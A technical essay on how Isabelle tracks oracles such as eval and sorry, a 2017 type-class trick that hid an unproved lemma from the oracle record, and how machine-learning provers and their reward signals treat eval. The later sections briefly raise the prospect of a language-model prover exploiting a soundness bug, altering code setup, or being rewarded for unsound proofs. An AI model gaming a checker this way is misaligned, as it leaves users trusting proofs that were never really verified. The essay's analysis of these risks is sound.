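When a user gives a theorem a name, Isabelle moves its list into a separate node and leaves a link to that node in the theorem. A lemma that a thousand later proofs use therefore needs only one copy of its list. Berghofer and Makarius, in *Pure/thm_deps.ML*, implement the command thm_oracles, which follows all these links and prints every oracle it finds. We can apply it to the fib example:

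```
lemma fib_simp: "fib 20 = 6765" by code_simp
lemma fib_norm: "fib 20 = 6765" by normalization
lemma fib_eval: "fib 20 = 6765" by eval

lemma fib_next: "fib 20 + 1 = 6766" by (simp add: fib_eval)

thm_oracles fib_simp
thm_oracles fib_norm
thm_oracles fib_eval
thm_oracles fib_next
```

Each call prints the heading "oracles:" and then the following names.

| Theorem | Oracles listed |
|---|---|
| fib_simp | none |
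| fib_norm | normalization_by_evaluation |
| fib_eval | holds_by_evaluation |
| fib_next | holds_by_evaluation |

The first three theorems have the same statement but different marks, because the mark depends on how a theorem was derived. The proof of fib_next uses only simp, but it cites fib_eval, so fib_next inherits fib_eval's oracle. If the user proves fib_eval with code_simp instead and reruns the theory, the mark disappears from both theorems.

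If a proof by real_asymp has called approximation, the command lists approximation's oracle too.

Looking only for the two names in the table is therefore not enough. Any imported proof tool may also have its own oracle, and oracle names change. In 2008, the oracle behind eval was called eval_oracle. Anyone who wants to rule out evaluation should check that the list of oracles is empty.

Requiring an empty list can exclude harmless theorems. Isabelle's quick_and_dirty option lets users skip proofs during development, but it also makes Isabelle skip some of the internal proofs behind definitions of functions and data types. A theorem about such a function can then depend on skip_proof, the oracle for missing proofs, even though its author proved everything in the ordinary way.

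### What the mark leaves out

The theory B described earlier proves −7 mod 2 = −1 by eval because it imports a theory A with a wrong adaptation to ML's rem. For this theorem, thm_oracles prints holds_by_evaluation, the same as for fib_eval. The oracle receives the proposition and what it needs to compile a program for it, but the theorem keeps neither the program nor the adaptations.

According to Isabelle's *more position information for oracles (e.g. "skip_proof" for 'sorry')* (2020), the record contains not only the oracle's name but also the proposition it asserted and the position of the call, if the setting Proofterm.proofs was at least 1 at the time. The proposition would help with the remainder example, since a reader can see that −7 mod 2 = −1 is wrong, but it would help less with a claim about a thousand-digit number. The position is that of the eval call in B, although the mistake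 is in A.

A reader who has the theories can learn more by rerunning the proof. Haftmann's implementation of eval has a tracing option, code_runtime_trace, which is off by default. With it on, Isabelle prints the term and the generated ML program before running the program, so the call to rem would be visible. But the reader has to find the call in a program that can be long, and know that rem rounds differently from Isabelle's mod.

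The list also omits axioms. If a user declares fib 20 = 6764 as an axiom and derives False from it, thm_oracles prints an empty list, because the kernel treats axioms and oracles separately. A theorem with no oracles can therefore still depend on a false axiom. Lean records each result of native_decide as an axiom, so a single list covers both.

### An oracle lost through a type class

In July 2017, users on Isabelle's mailing list discussed a way to make the mark disappear. It used type classes. A slightly simplified version looks like this:

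```
lemma wrong: "(1::nat) + 1 = 3" sorry

class strange = semiring_1 +
  assumes strange_sum: "1 + 1 = 3"

instance nat :: strange
  by intro_classes (rule wrong)

lemma laundered: "(1::nat) + 1 = 3" by (rule strange_sum)
```

The command sorry marks the first lemma with skip_proof. The class strange contains the types in which 1 + 1 = 3, and the instance command uses the unproved lemma to add the natural numbers to it. The last lemma applies the law of the class to the natural numbers. It depends on the first lemma as much as if its proof had used that lemma directly, but at the time its derivation did not show this.

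The mark got lost when the kernel checked class membership. The law strange_sum holds for every type in the class, so before applying it to nat, the kernel has to establish that nat belongs to the class. It did this by looking nat up in its table of proved instances. This was logically fine, since an instance enters the table only after Isabelle has accepted a proof, but the kernel did not add the oracles behind that proof to the new theorem's record.

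Kubota took the example further, with a class whose law was the contradiction "1 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 1 ≠ 3". This led to a theorem that stated False. A small command that checked the derivation of the contradictory law for skip_proof gave no warning. Kubota pointed out that the trick still needed sorry, so it hid a missing proof but gave no new way to prove False. Searching for the word sorry would have found it, but only if the reader had also searched every imported theory. The trick would presumably have hidden eval too if the instance proof had ended in "by eval".

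Current releases do not have this gap. *oracle/thm dependencies for class instantiations* (Makarius, August 2019) announced that derivations now include reasoning about type classes. Whenever an inference replaces a type variable with a type, the kernel tracks the class memberships this requires. It later discharges them with the instance proofs, so the record includes any oracles those proofs used. Makarius measured a slowdown of 2% to 10%, which he considered rather small for a change that affects so many inferences.

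The announcement included a test theory. It declares a type without specifying its elements, uses sorry in place of a proof that the type has only one element, and derives x = y for any two elements. A second version moves the sorry into a lemma that the instance proof cites. The theory then calls thm_oracles, which was new at the time, on both results.

According to Makarius, the change completed work dating back to 1994, when he added type-class inferences, and 1996, when Paulson added oracles. He wrote that the developers could only then officially claim that "oracles are tracked by the inference kernel". The repair appeared in the April 2020 release, according to the list of changes for Isabelle (2020). Users of older versions cannot rely on an empty list of oracles if the theories declare type-class instances.

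### Can a separate checker replay the proof?

A separate program can repeat the inferences in a full proof term, but not an oracle step. The definition of Isabelle's proof terms that Méric quotes on the mailing list has a constructor called Oracle, which contains the oracle's name, the proposition and some types. For fib_eval, the proof term records that holds_by_evaluation produced the proposition, but it doesn't record any of the 21,891 calls of fib.

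The verified checker by Nipkow and Roßkopf uses its own proof terms. Their eight constructors cover axioms, assumptions, the introduction and elimination rules, and membership in a type class, but not oracles. Handwritten ML code translates Isabelle's proof terms for the checker and rejects oracle steps. Nobody has verified this code, but a mistake in how it translates proofs would not make the checker accept a false theorem, because the checker still checks that the translated proof proves the stated proposition. None of the theories in Nipkow and Roßkopf's tests contained an oracle.

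The checker runs each time Isabelle proves a new named theorem, and it treats the theorems already proved as axioms. The proof of fib_next consists of ordinary rewriting and a reference to fib_eval, so it would pass if someone checked it alone and took fib_eval as given. The checker finds the oracle when it reaches fib_eval, so a reader needs the result for every lemma, not just the final theorem.

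A proof by code_simp contains no oracle, so the checker could in principle replay it, but in practice it might not reach such a proof. Nipkow and Roßkopf checked 55,000 lines of set theory in 25 minutes, but only 10,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, about 12% of the main library, in 26 minutes. That part covers the basic logic, sets, functions, orderings, lattices and groups. The checker spends much of its time confirming that types and terms are well formed, which is harder in Isabelle/HOL because of its type classes. The proof term for fib_simp would also have to record tens of thousands of rewriting steps, each with several inferences.

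### What a build rejects

Most people who rely on an Isabelle development never call thm_oracles. They run isabelle build and regard the theorems as proved if it finishes without an error. The build rejects sorry by default. According to Isabelle's reference manual, sorry works only in interactive use or with quick_and_dirty switched on, and facts obtained from it are "not the real thing".

A build accepts eval and normalization without a warning. Both sorry and eval create theorems through an oracle, but the build restricts only sorry, through the quick_and_dirty option, which the code behind eval does not check. Isabelle treats eval as a finished proof by a method the user has chosen to trust, and sorry as a placeholder for an unwritten proof.

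Programs that inspect theorems can make the same distinction without their authors intending it. The source file that implements thm_oracles also contains a function called has_skip_proof, which tests only for the oracle behind sorry. Someone who uses it to look for incomplete proofs will get the answer "no" for fib_eval. The function all_oracles returns the complete list, and a user can make the build fail if that list is not empty:

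```
ML ‹
  if null (Thm_Deps.all_oracles @{thms main_result}) then ()
  else error "main_result depends on an oracle"
›
```

Calling thm_oracles in the theory would not have this effect, because the command only prints.

Isabelle2025-1 lacked the default protection against sorry, which Isabelle2025-2 restored in January 2026. Makarius explained that users who had to stay with Isabelle2025-1 could restore the protection by turning off the show_results option on the command line. The fault affected whether Isabelle allowed sorry in a build, not how it tracked oracles, so thm_oracles should still have listed skip_proof for the affected theorems.

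### What the Archive of Formal Proofs requires

The Archive of Formal Proofs is a refereed online collection of Isabelle developments. Its *Entry Submission* rules prohibit sorry, smt_oracle, back and sledgehammer, but do not mention eval, normalization or oracles in general. An automatic checker looks for most violations during submission.

The Archive's ban on smt_oracle comes closest to a rule about trust. Isabelle can send a goal to an external program called an SMT solver, which decides formulas about things like numbers and arrays. The smt method replays the solver's proof in the kernel, while smt_oracle accepts the solver's answer without replaying a proof. Lammich gave this difference as the reason the Archive allows smt but not smt_oracle, in a mailing list thread started by Rodríguez Caballero.

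The rules reflect concerns about maintenance as well as trust. Until October 2017 the Archive also prohibited smt, although the kernel checks its proofs. As Unruh recalled in the same thread, the reason given in the guidelines was that external tools were outside the editors' control and might stop working. This matters to the Archive's maintainers because they have to keep every entry running with each new Isabelle release. They have little reason to object to eval on these grounds, since it uses the ML compiler that comes with Isabelle. Under the rules, eval is even slightly more convenient than code_simp for long calculations, because authors should add a comment to any proof step that takes longer than about a minute.

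There seems to be no published count of the entries that use eval. Searching the Archive's files for "by eval" would give a rough lower bound, but it would miss calls inside longer proof commands and methods that evaluate under another name. It would also miss entries that depend on eval only through lemmas imported from other entries, a kind of reuse the Archive encourages. An accurate count would require building the whole Archive and applying all_oracles to every theorem in it, and the kernel has recorded the information needed for this since 2020.

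## Why use them, and can the speed be had without the trust?

The Flyspeck project, which checked the proof of the Kepler conjecture, used Isabelle for a computation that would have been very hard to do by rewriting. According to the conjecture, no packing of equal balls can fill more than π/√18 (about 74%) of space. Hales's proof rules out the possible counterexamples one by one, so a computer first has to list them.

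### Two billion graphs

Each possible counterexample gives a plane graph, a network drawn without crossings, whose points stand for balls near a central ball. Hales calls such a graph tame if it meets certain conditions required of every counterexample, such as having only faces with three to six sides. A Java program listed the tame graphs in the original proof, and the journal's referees never completely certified the computer calculations.

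For Flyspeck, Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote the program as functions in Isabelle/HOL. The program starts with a polygon, divides faces into smaller ones in every possible way, and drops graphs that cannot become tame. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes a long interactive proof that this enumeration misses no tame graph. The remaining claim is that every graph the program produces matches one in a stored list. This claim has no free variables, so Isabelle can prove it by running compiled ML code, as eval does.

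The first version generated 23 million graphs and found at most 2,771 tame ones, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). A later version of the proof used a different definition of tameness, so the program had to go through two billion graphs, and the list of tame graphs grew to 18,762. After some optimisation, this took only a few hours. The work also uncovered a bug in how the Java program handled symmetry. The bug was harmless in the original proof, but it caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two graphs.

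The rest of Flyspeck is in HOL Light, a relative of Isabelle/HOL with a kernel of a few hundred lines. That kernel cannot accept the result of a compiled program, so the classification of tame graphs appears in HOL Light as an assumption:

inequalities ∧ tame classification ⟹ Kepler conjecture.

Members of the project translated the statement of the classification, and every definition it uses, by hand. Hales and colleagues call this translation their "single greatest vulnerability to error". They don't mention the code generator there, although the classification depends on it too. The classification appears in the HOL Light theorem only as an assumption, so readers have to go to Isabelle to learn that its proof used evaluation.

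HOL Light derived the result of every arithmetic operation in the inequalities as a theorem, without such a shortcut. The team had split the inequalities into more than 23,000 smaller cases. Checking them took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud, and a second run on other machines took about 9,370.

### How much faster is evaluation?

Aehlig, Haftmann and Nipkow (2012) compared eval, normalization and the simplifier in *A compiled implementation of normalisation by evaluation*, using Isabelle 2011 on a laptop. They gave all three the same equations and the same order of evaluation, so the simplifier worked much as code_simp does. The table shows the running times relative to normalization.

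| Task | eval | normalization | Simplifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann function of 3 and 12, in unary | 0.07 | 1 | 45 |
| Rotating a list of 10 integers 50 million times | 0.07 | 1 | 128 |
| Sorting the integers from 10,000 down to 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1,287 |

Eval was about 600 to 26,000 times as fast as the simplifier. The larger ratios are rough because the simplifier could not handle the last two tasks at full size, so its times are extrapolated from smaller inputs. The times printed in seconds for these two tasks would make the simplifier another hundred times slower, but they look like a misprint. The figures for normalization may have changed since April 2025, when its compiled functions began to carry types.

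If these ratios applied to the graph enumeration, a run that takes three hours with eval would take the simplifier between 80 days and nine years, if it did not run out of memory. Eighty days is less than the processor time Flyspeck spent on the inequalities. A proof by rewriting might therefore have been possible on many processors, but nobody would have wanted to repeat it after each change to the definitions.

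For small goals, code_simp may finish sooner than eval, even when the compiled calculation takes only a few microseconds. Eval and normalization must first generate and compile a program, which typically took 0.1 seconds or less in these tests, while the simplifier can start at once. Larger programs can take longer to compile. The code for an early version of the graph enumeration took about a second to generate and compile for eval but 40 seconds for normalization, mostly because the ML compiler was slow to process the complicated patterns of one function.

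code_simp is the simplest way to avoid the extra trust, and it is often fast enough. But its running time can grow quickly. In measurements published in 2025, it computed the factorial of 256 in 14 seconds and the factorial of 512 in 202 seconds.

### Libraries that depend on compiled code

Matrix algorithms are a typical case where rewriting is too slow. Aransay and Divasón (2018), in *Applications of the Gauss-Jordan algorithm, done right*, verified a method that computes determinants, inverses and solutions of linear equations. They could run it inside Isabelle by rewriting, but found it "unusable in practice, except for testing small examples". One reason was that they represented a matrix as a function from positions to entries, which is convenient in proofs but slow to compute with. They then generated Standard ML and Haskell programs, which correctly computed some large-integer determinants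 that had exposed a bug in Mathematica.

The library of bounded operators by Unruh and Rodríguez Caballero uses compiled code to prove theorems, for instance that one subspace lies inside another. A subspace usually contains infinitely many vectors, so the library represents it by a finite list of vectors that span it. The program adds two subspaces by joining their lists, and the joined list spans the sum by a proved code equation. With such equations for each operation, eval can settle questions about infinite sets in one step. Since the equations are theorems, a user could try code_simp on the same goals, but code_simp would have to carry out all the matrix arithmetic in the kernel.

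### Certificates

Some computations are hard to carry out but easy to check. An untrusted program can then do the hard part and return a certificate, extra information that lets the kernel confirm the answer quickly.

Take the claim that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. A program can find 21 with Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the larger number by a remainder. With a little more bookkeeping, the same program finds two integers, called Bézout coefficients, that express 21 in terms of the original numbers. It returns these equations:

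1071 = 21 · 51

462 = 21 · 22

21 = 7 · 462 − 3 · 1071

By the first two equations, 21 divides both numbers. Any number c that divides both also divides 7 · 462 and 3 · 1071, and hence their difference, which is 21. So no common divisor is greater than 21. A user proves this once, as a theorem about all integers, and afterwards the kernel only has to check three equations for each pair of numbers.

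The saving is greatest when Euclid's algorithm needs many steps, as it does for neighbouring Fibonacci numbers. It takes 18 divisions to find that 6765 and 4181 have no common divisor except 1. The equation

4181 · 4181 − 2584 · 6765 = 1

proves the same thing with two multiplications and a subtraction. As in the earlier example of division by 7, a wrong answer from the program would only make the proof fail.

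Flyspeck used certificates on a large scale. In its last stage it had to show that 43,078 systems of linear inequalities have no solution. Hales and colleagues give this small example:

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0.

The certificate consists mainly of the weights 0.704 and 1 for the first two inequalities. Multiplying by these weights and adding gives 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176. Since x is at least 5 and y is at least 0, the left side is at least 8.52, which is a contradiction. An ordinary optimisation program found approximate weights for each system, and a second program adjusted them until the arithmetic was exact. Neither program had to be correct. HOL Light checked all the systems in about 15 hours on one computer.

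This method adds nothing to the trusted base, but it requires a suitable certificate, and many computations have none much shorter than the computation itself. For example, the obvious way to check that fib 20 is 6765 is to compute fib 20 again. It is also hard to see what short certificate could show that a list of tame graphs is complete. Even with a certificate, the kernel must still do the arithmetic. For Flyspeck's nonlinear inequalities, an untrusted search had already worked out how to divide each problem into manageable pieces, but the kernel still needed 5,000 hours.

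### Proving the evaluator correct

If the kernel can't check each result, one can instead try to prove that the evaluator always returns correct results. Aehlig and Nipkow did this for a model of normalization. Let t be a term, and suppose that the program compiled from t finishes and that t′ is the term read back from its result. They prove that

t →* t′,

which means that some sequence of rewriting steps with the original equations leads from t to t′. The proof assigns a term to every intermediate state of the program. Each program step either leaves this term unchanged or corresponds to rewriting steps. The model allows any order of evaluation and any choice among matching equations, so the theorem doesn't depend on details of ML.

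The model differs from the running code in more than its lack of types. It starts from a fixed set of equations, whereas Isabelle first has to produce them by translating theorems and removing type classes. Isabelle also restores the types afterwards, a step the model doesn't include. The 2012 paper treats the equality test `same` and the special handling of case distinctions as extensions and gives informal arguments for them.

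Both extensions were later involved in problems. Aehlig and colleagues write that if `same` returns true, its two arguments definitely denote the same value. That is correct in a language without types, but in Isabelle it failed for `card UNIV` at two different types. The evaluation that Lochbihler found running forever involved case distinctions. The formal proof is good evidence that the basic algorithm is right, but it does not reduce what users of normalization have to trust, because Isabelle runs separate, handwritten ML code.

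For compiled programs, a more complete solution uses CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler. A verified translation from Isabelle/HOL functions to CakeML has existed since 2018. It first replaces type classes with dictionaries, and Isabelle proves for each function that the old and new versions agree. Haftmann and Nipkow had justified this step for the ordinary code generator only on paper. Next, Isabelle represents the functions as data inside the logic, again with a proof for each one. The remaining stages are Isabelle/HOL functions, and a single proof shows for every input that if the CakeML program finishes with a value, the original equations rewrite the input to the corresponding value.

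The development has about 20,000 lines, most of them proofs. In the 2018 version, users had to complete functions with missing cases before translating them, and some of the automatic proofs were too slow for practical use. The translation did not yet use CakeML's built-in integers, which would be a serious disadvantage in long calculations. It also stopped at CakeML's source language, and the next step was to connect it to the verified compiler for machine code.

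Even with that connection, an oracle would have to turn the program's answer into a theorem. Users would no longer need to trust an unverified translation, but they would need to trust the computer, the operating system, and the code that starts the program and reads its output. They would also need to trust HOL4, in which CakeML's developers proved their compiler correct.

### How other provers compute

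Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and HOL Light have almost the same logic, which contains no rule for computation. *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2025) explains why rewriting is slow in all three. Even a number is a compound term. For example, 5 is Bit1 (Bit0 (Bit1 0)), with its binary digits written from right to left. To add two numbers, the prover applies lemmas about single digits, and every application passes through the kernel.

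HOL4's EVAL uses a rewriting machine designed by Bruno Barras. Aehlig and colleagues note that it is as general as normalization but still goes through the kernel. To make it faster, HOL4's developers extended the kernel's terms with a way to postpone substitutions. HOL Light also rewrites, with a simpler kernel. Abrahamsson and colleagues compared both with Isabelle's code_simp and with compute, a new function in the Candle prover. The times are in seconds.

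| Task | Isabelle, code_simp | HOL4, EVAL | HOL Light, rewriting | Candle, compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial of 1,024 | 2,451 | 127 | 17.6 | under 0.001 |
| Primes up to 2,048 | 132 | 24.2 | 83.4 | 0.009 |
| Reversing a list of 2,048 numbers 1,000 times | 791 | 9.5 | 4,203 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 steps of Conway's Game of Life | 1,466 | 568 | 14,623 | 8.0 |

The three rewriting methods need no trust beyond their kernels, and which of them is fastest depends on the task. HOL Light was the fastest of the three at factorials and by far the slowest at reversing lists. Candle's compute was at least 70 times as fast as any of them on every task. The comparison doesn't include eval, so it doesn't show how close compute comes to compiled ML.

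In the logic of Rocq (formerly Coq), unlike Isabelle's, terms that compute to the same result are interchangeable, so the kernel has to compute anyway. The command vm_compute does this quickly by compiling terms to bytecode, a compact code for an abstract machine. Grégoire and Leroy (2002) adapted the machine behind OCaml's bytecode interpreter to handle terms with variables, and proved their method correct in *A compiled implementation of strong reduction*. The adapted machine became part of Rocq's trusted kernel, so a proof that uses it needs no oracle and, unlike one by Lean's native_decide, no additional axiom. But a fault in the machine would be a fault in the kernel, and the theorems it affected would not be marked. Users also can't give vm_compute proved equations, such as the associativity of joining lists, as Isabelle's users can for normalization.

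Candle's compute is also part of a kernel, but a machine-checked proof covers the running code. Candle is a version of HOL Light whose developers proved in HOL4 that it produces only valid theorems. To evaluate the sum of the list [5, 9, 1], compute translates the term into a data structure of numbers and pairs. An interpreter then performs the additions with CakeML's built-in integers. Finally, compute translates the answer back and returns the theorem that the sum is 15.

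Abrahamsson and colleagues proved that every theorem compute returns can be derived by the ordinary rules of the logic, so Candle never has to construct the derivation. Haftmann and Nipkow's argument for Isabelle's code generator uses the same idea, but the proof for Candle extends to the implementation, because a tool produced Candle's CakeML code from the verified functions and proved that the two agree. Built-in arithmetic is also safer than in an Isabelle adaptation, because the caller has to supply theorems showing that operations such as + have their usual meaning in the current theory, and compute checks that these are the right theorems.

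The interpreter accepts only a restricted, untyped language in which functions generally cannot take other functions as arguments. Abrahamsson and colleagues also copied compute into HOL4's kernel with small changes, for example to suit the different way HOL4 represents numbers. Because the restricted language made compute awkward to use directly, they wrote a tool for HOL4 that translates many ordinary definitions into it. The tool proves each translation correct, so its users don't need to trust it. With compute and this tool, HOL4 could run the CakeML compiler inside the logic about ten times as fast as before. The soundness proof is for Candle's version, so HOL4 users have to trust that the copy is faithful, and they also have to trust the ML system that runs it.

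Isabelle could in principle adopt the same design. Its developers would have to add an interpreter to the kernel, and a tool outside the kernel would have to translate Isabelle's definitions, including their type classes, into the restricted language. The translation to CakeML already removes type classes, with a proof for each function.

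## Do machine-learning provers for Isabelle allow them?

Several of these provers use eval, and none discussed here has a stated rule against eval or normalization. In three systems, the harness itself tries eval as part of a fixed list of tactics that dates to 2022. ("Tactic" is the field's usual word for what Isabelle calls a proof method.) The published descriptions of most other systems mention neither method.

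In *IsaMini*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 58 recent papers on neural theorem proving, only 8 of which used Isabelle. Some researchers who used to work on Isabelle have turned to Lean.

### Eleven tactics from 2022

Many of the Isabelle experiments run on PISA (Portal to ISAbelle), which lets a Python program send proof steps to a running Isabelle session. Its web page, *PISA (Portal to ISAbelle)*, also offers tools for testing automated provers and extracting existing proofs. PISA builds on a library by Unruh, whose documentation, *scala-isabelle*, lists PISA as a reinforcement learning environment. PISA's page gives no rule about which proofs count, so whoever runs an experiment has to set one. A benchmark of about 3,000 goals from the Archive of Formal Proofs is also called PISA.

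Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, used PISA for a method with three stages. First, a person or a language model writes an informal proof. A language model then turns it into a formal sketch, which is an Isabelle proof whose intermediate claims still lack proofs. Finally, an automated prover tries to fill each gap, beginning with these eleven tactics:

```
auto, simp, blast, fastforce, force, eval, presburger,
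sos, arith, linarith, auto simp: field_simps
```

The list of tactics includes eval, but not normalization or code_simp. Each tactic gets ten seconds. If they all fail, the prover calls Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes the goal to external provers and rebuilds any proof they find with Isabelle's own methods. The kernel checks the rebuilt proof, so Sledgehammer needs no oracle here.

Jiang and colleagues accept a proof if Isabelle verifies it and it contains neither sorry nor oops, a command that abandons a proof. A proof that ends in "by eval" meets both conditions. They write that once a proof assistant has checked a proof, "we are guaranteed its correctness". Where eval has filled a gap, this guarantee depends on the code generator and code setup as well as the kernel.

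Sledgehammer alone proved 10.4% of the 244 test problems, and adding the eleven tactics raised this to 20.9%, or about 25 more problems. The full method reached 39.3% with informal proofs written by humans. Jiang and colleagues don't break these results down by tactic, so we know only that eval added at most about 25 problems in the comparison without sketches, and it may have added far fewer. None of the eight finished proofs they print uses eval.

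### Why competition problems invite eval

Those 244 problems come from miniF2F, a collection of 488 problems at the level of high-school competitions. Many of the original problems ask for a number. A proof assistant needs a statement to prove, so the people who formalised the problems put the answer into the statement. One problem asks for the remainder when 1529 is divided by 6, and its Isabelle version is

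```
theorem mathd_numbertheory_551:
  "1529 mod 6 = (5::nat)"
```

Finding the answer might have taken some thought, but eval can check it by calculation alone because the statement is a ground term about natural numbers.

In the proof that Jiang and colleagues print, however, auto solves this goal. If their prover tries the tactics in the order listed, it runs eval only after auto, simp, blast, fastforce and force have failed. Those five can do small calculations by rewriting, so eval would matter mainly for longer ones.

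Eval can't help with problems whose statements contain variables, even when the solution is mostly arithmetic. In another miniF2F problem, a plumber charges n dollars for a visit and x dollars per hour. Given that n + x = 97 and n + 5x = 265, the goal is to prove that n + 2x = 139. The printed proof derives x = 42 and n = 55, after which only 55 + 84 = 139 remains. But eval would still reject the goal because it contains variables. It would work only if the sketch stated the final sum with numbers in place of the variables.

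The theories that a harness imports can also affect whether eval succeeds. To prove that 2²⁰¹⁰ leaves the remainder 4 when divided by 10 using Isabelle's default unary numbers, the program would have to build 2²⁰¹⁰ Sucs, which no computer could store. If the harness imports Code_Target_Nat, the same proof should finish almost at once, because ML's built-in integers can hold a number with 606 digits. The import also adds the adaptations for these integers to the trusted base, which a researcher who chose it to raise the success rate might not consider.

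There seems to be no published count of miniF2F proofs that use eval. The problem statements are clearly suited to it, but that doesn't show how many of the problems need it.

### Who reused the list?

*ProofAug* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list, again with eval. The model writes a complete proof instead of a sketch. If Isabelle rejects a step, the harness replaces it with sorry and continues, which shows how much of the proof's structure is sound. Automated tactics then try to fill the gaps. When they fail, the harness discards the larger block around the gap and tries the tactics on that block's claim directly.

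Liu and colleagues' method solved 61.9% of the miniF2F test problems, and 66.0% after they corrected the dataset and allowed more attempts. They ran Isabelle2022 through PISA and used an existing language model without training it on Isabelle's verdicts, so a wrong verdict could have raised their score but not changed the model.

Liu and colleagues also describe several systems that came between the two. LEGO-Prover collects proved lemmas in a growing library, Lyra gives the model the error from its last attempt, and SubgoalXL had the best previous result with Isabelle, 56.1%. In all three, as in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, the model leaves gaps for automated provers to fill. This doesn't settle whether they also use the eleven tactics, since Sledgehammer can fill gaps without them.

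*HybridProver* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the third system that tries eval, and its list of eleven tactics is exactly the one from 2022. It combines one model that writes whole proofs with another that proposes single tactics. If a whole proof fails, the harness keeps its correct parts and replaces the rest with sorry. The second model, Sledgehammer and the eleven tactics then try to fill the gaps.

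With this approach, HybridProver solved 73.8% of the test problems, or 180 of 244. Without Sledgehammer and the eleven tactics, the two models solved 71.3%, or 174. So the fixed list can have added at most six problems, far fewer than in 2022. One likely reason is that the model had already learned to propose most of the useful tactics itself. It may also have learned to propose eval, because its training data came from Isabelle's standard library and the Archive of Formal Proofs, which permits eval. Hu and colleagues don't report how often the model proposed it.

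ProofAug and HybridProver check incomplete proofs, so they need an Isabelle session that accepts sorry. The harness therefore has to make sure that no sorry is left in the final proof.

### Training on the verdict

HybridProver is also the clearest case of a model that learns from whether Isabelle accepts its proofs. Hu and colleagues first trained their models to imitate existing proofs and then used reinforcement learning. For each theorem, the model wrote 16 proofs, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The rewards were as follows.

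| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Isabelle verifies the proof | 1.0 |
| The syntax is valid but verification fails | 0.2 |
| The output is invalid | 0.0 |
| The output contains sorry or a malformed pattern | Penalty of 0.2 |

Hu and colleagues don't mention oracles or axioms. Under the rule as published, a correct proof by eval gets the full reward of 1.0, the same as a proof that the kernel has checked step by step. They call Isabelle "an accurate and reliable reward signal" and explain in an appendix that users needn't worry about generated proofs, because the kernel checks them. The kernel does check the Sledgehammer proofs they discuss there, but it doesn't check a proof by eval.

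A fault in eval could have done only limited damage in this training, because people had already proved all the theorems used. The theorems were a random 1% of Hu and colleagues' dataset, about 2,000 in all. Such a fault could have earned the model a reward for a bad proof of one of these theorems, but it could hardly have earned a reward for proving a false statement.

This protection is missing when the training goals are new. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to translate competition problems into Isabelle. They then trained an existing prover, Thor, on the translations by expert iteration, in which a prover attempts many goals and learns from its successful proofs. Thor's success rate on the miniF2F test set rose from 29.9% to 35.2%. But the language model translated only 25.3% of the problems perfectly. Some of the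 other translations may well have been false, and if a checker accepts a proof of a false statement, expert iteration adds that proof to the training data.

A newer system, Isabellm, learns from verdicts on a smaller scale. As Hou (2026) describes in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover*, a language model proposes proof commands and Isabelle checks them. Smaller models, some of them trained by reinforcement learning, learn from the outcomes of earlier attempts which proposals to try first, so the verdicts affect the order of the search but not the language model itself. The DeepIsaHOL project's long-term aim is to use Isabelle as an environment for reinforcement learning, according to its Ecosyste.ms page, *DeepIsaHOL*.

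### A proof language that mostly avoids tactics

Xu and colleagues have models write proofs in their own language, MiniLang, which has 16 commands, compared with more than 29 in Isar, Isabelle's own proof language. A model states intermediate claims with HAVE and closes each one with END, which calls an improved version of Sledgehammer. This version also uses auto and fastforce, but Xu and colleagues don't mention eval among its tools.

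MiniLang has no counterpart of sorry, but its APPLY command accepts "arbitrary tactics", which, as described, would include eval and normalization. Xu and colleagues discourage using APPLY and kept it for compatibility with existing proofs.

They produced their training data by translating about 290,000 proofs from Isar. The translator replaced a tactic with a call to Sledgehammer whenever Sledgehammer could prove the goal without it. This removed more than 95% of the tactics, and those that remained are probably not a representative sample. Sledgehammer is good at finding relevant lemmas, but a long calculation may need thousands of steps. If the original proofs used eval for such calculations, those uses were more likely than most tactics to stay in the data.

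Xu and colleagues state that MiniLang is sound if Isabelle's simplifiers, its tactics for cases and induction, and the improved Sledgehammer are sound. This condition doesn't cover tactics called through APPLY, so a proof that uses eval would also require the assumption that eval is sound.

Their best model proved 79.2% of the goals in the PISA benchmark with eight attempts at each. They used the checker to filter the training data, discarding rewritten proofs that Isabelle no longer accepted, and then to test the trained models. They did not use the checker's results on the models' own proofs for training. Eval is also less useful for goals from the Archive than for competition problems, because library lemmas are mostly general statements with variables.

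### Agents that write whole theories

In most of the systems above, the model receives a fixed statement and writes only its proof. Newer tools let a language model work on the surrounding theory as well. This matters for eval because the model could then change the code setup.

Paulson's *AI and Isabelle*, slides for a 2026 talk, describes three such tools by Hanno Becker and Dominic Mulligan. I/Q connects language-model agents to the Isabelle editor, where they can edit proofs alone or with a user. I/R lets the agents explore theories without the editor, and Isabelle Assistant responds to requests, such as to explain a piece of code. Paulson used the tools to translate the fair game theorem, a result about betting strategies, from Lean to Isabelle. The translation took hours and was fully automatic, but he writes that he has "no idea whether it is correct".

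The slides contain no rule about eval, but Paulson asks what happens if a language model exploits a soundness bug, and he wants people to inspect machine-written proofs and make them readable. Someone inspecting them would notice "by eval" in a short proof but could easily overlook it in a long one. When Paulson moved a geometry theorem from HOL Light to Isabelle, its proof grew from 214 lines to nearly 1,500, and he could only shorten it to 900.

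The largest projects produce far more text than that. Josef Urban connected ChatGPT or Claude to a proof checker in a long-running loop and formalised much of a topology textbook. The first version, for the Megalodon system, has 130,000 lines, and according to Paulson, Urban later repeated the exercise in HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL. Kaliszyk's large body of machine-written Isabelle comes from similar work. A written rule about oracles would be more useful for projects of this size than for a single theorem, because nobody is likely to read every line.

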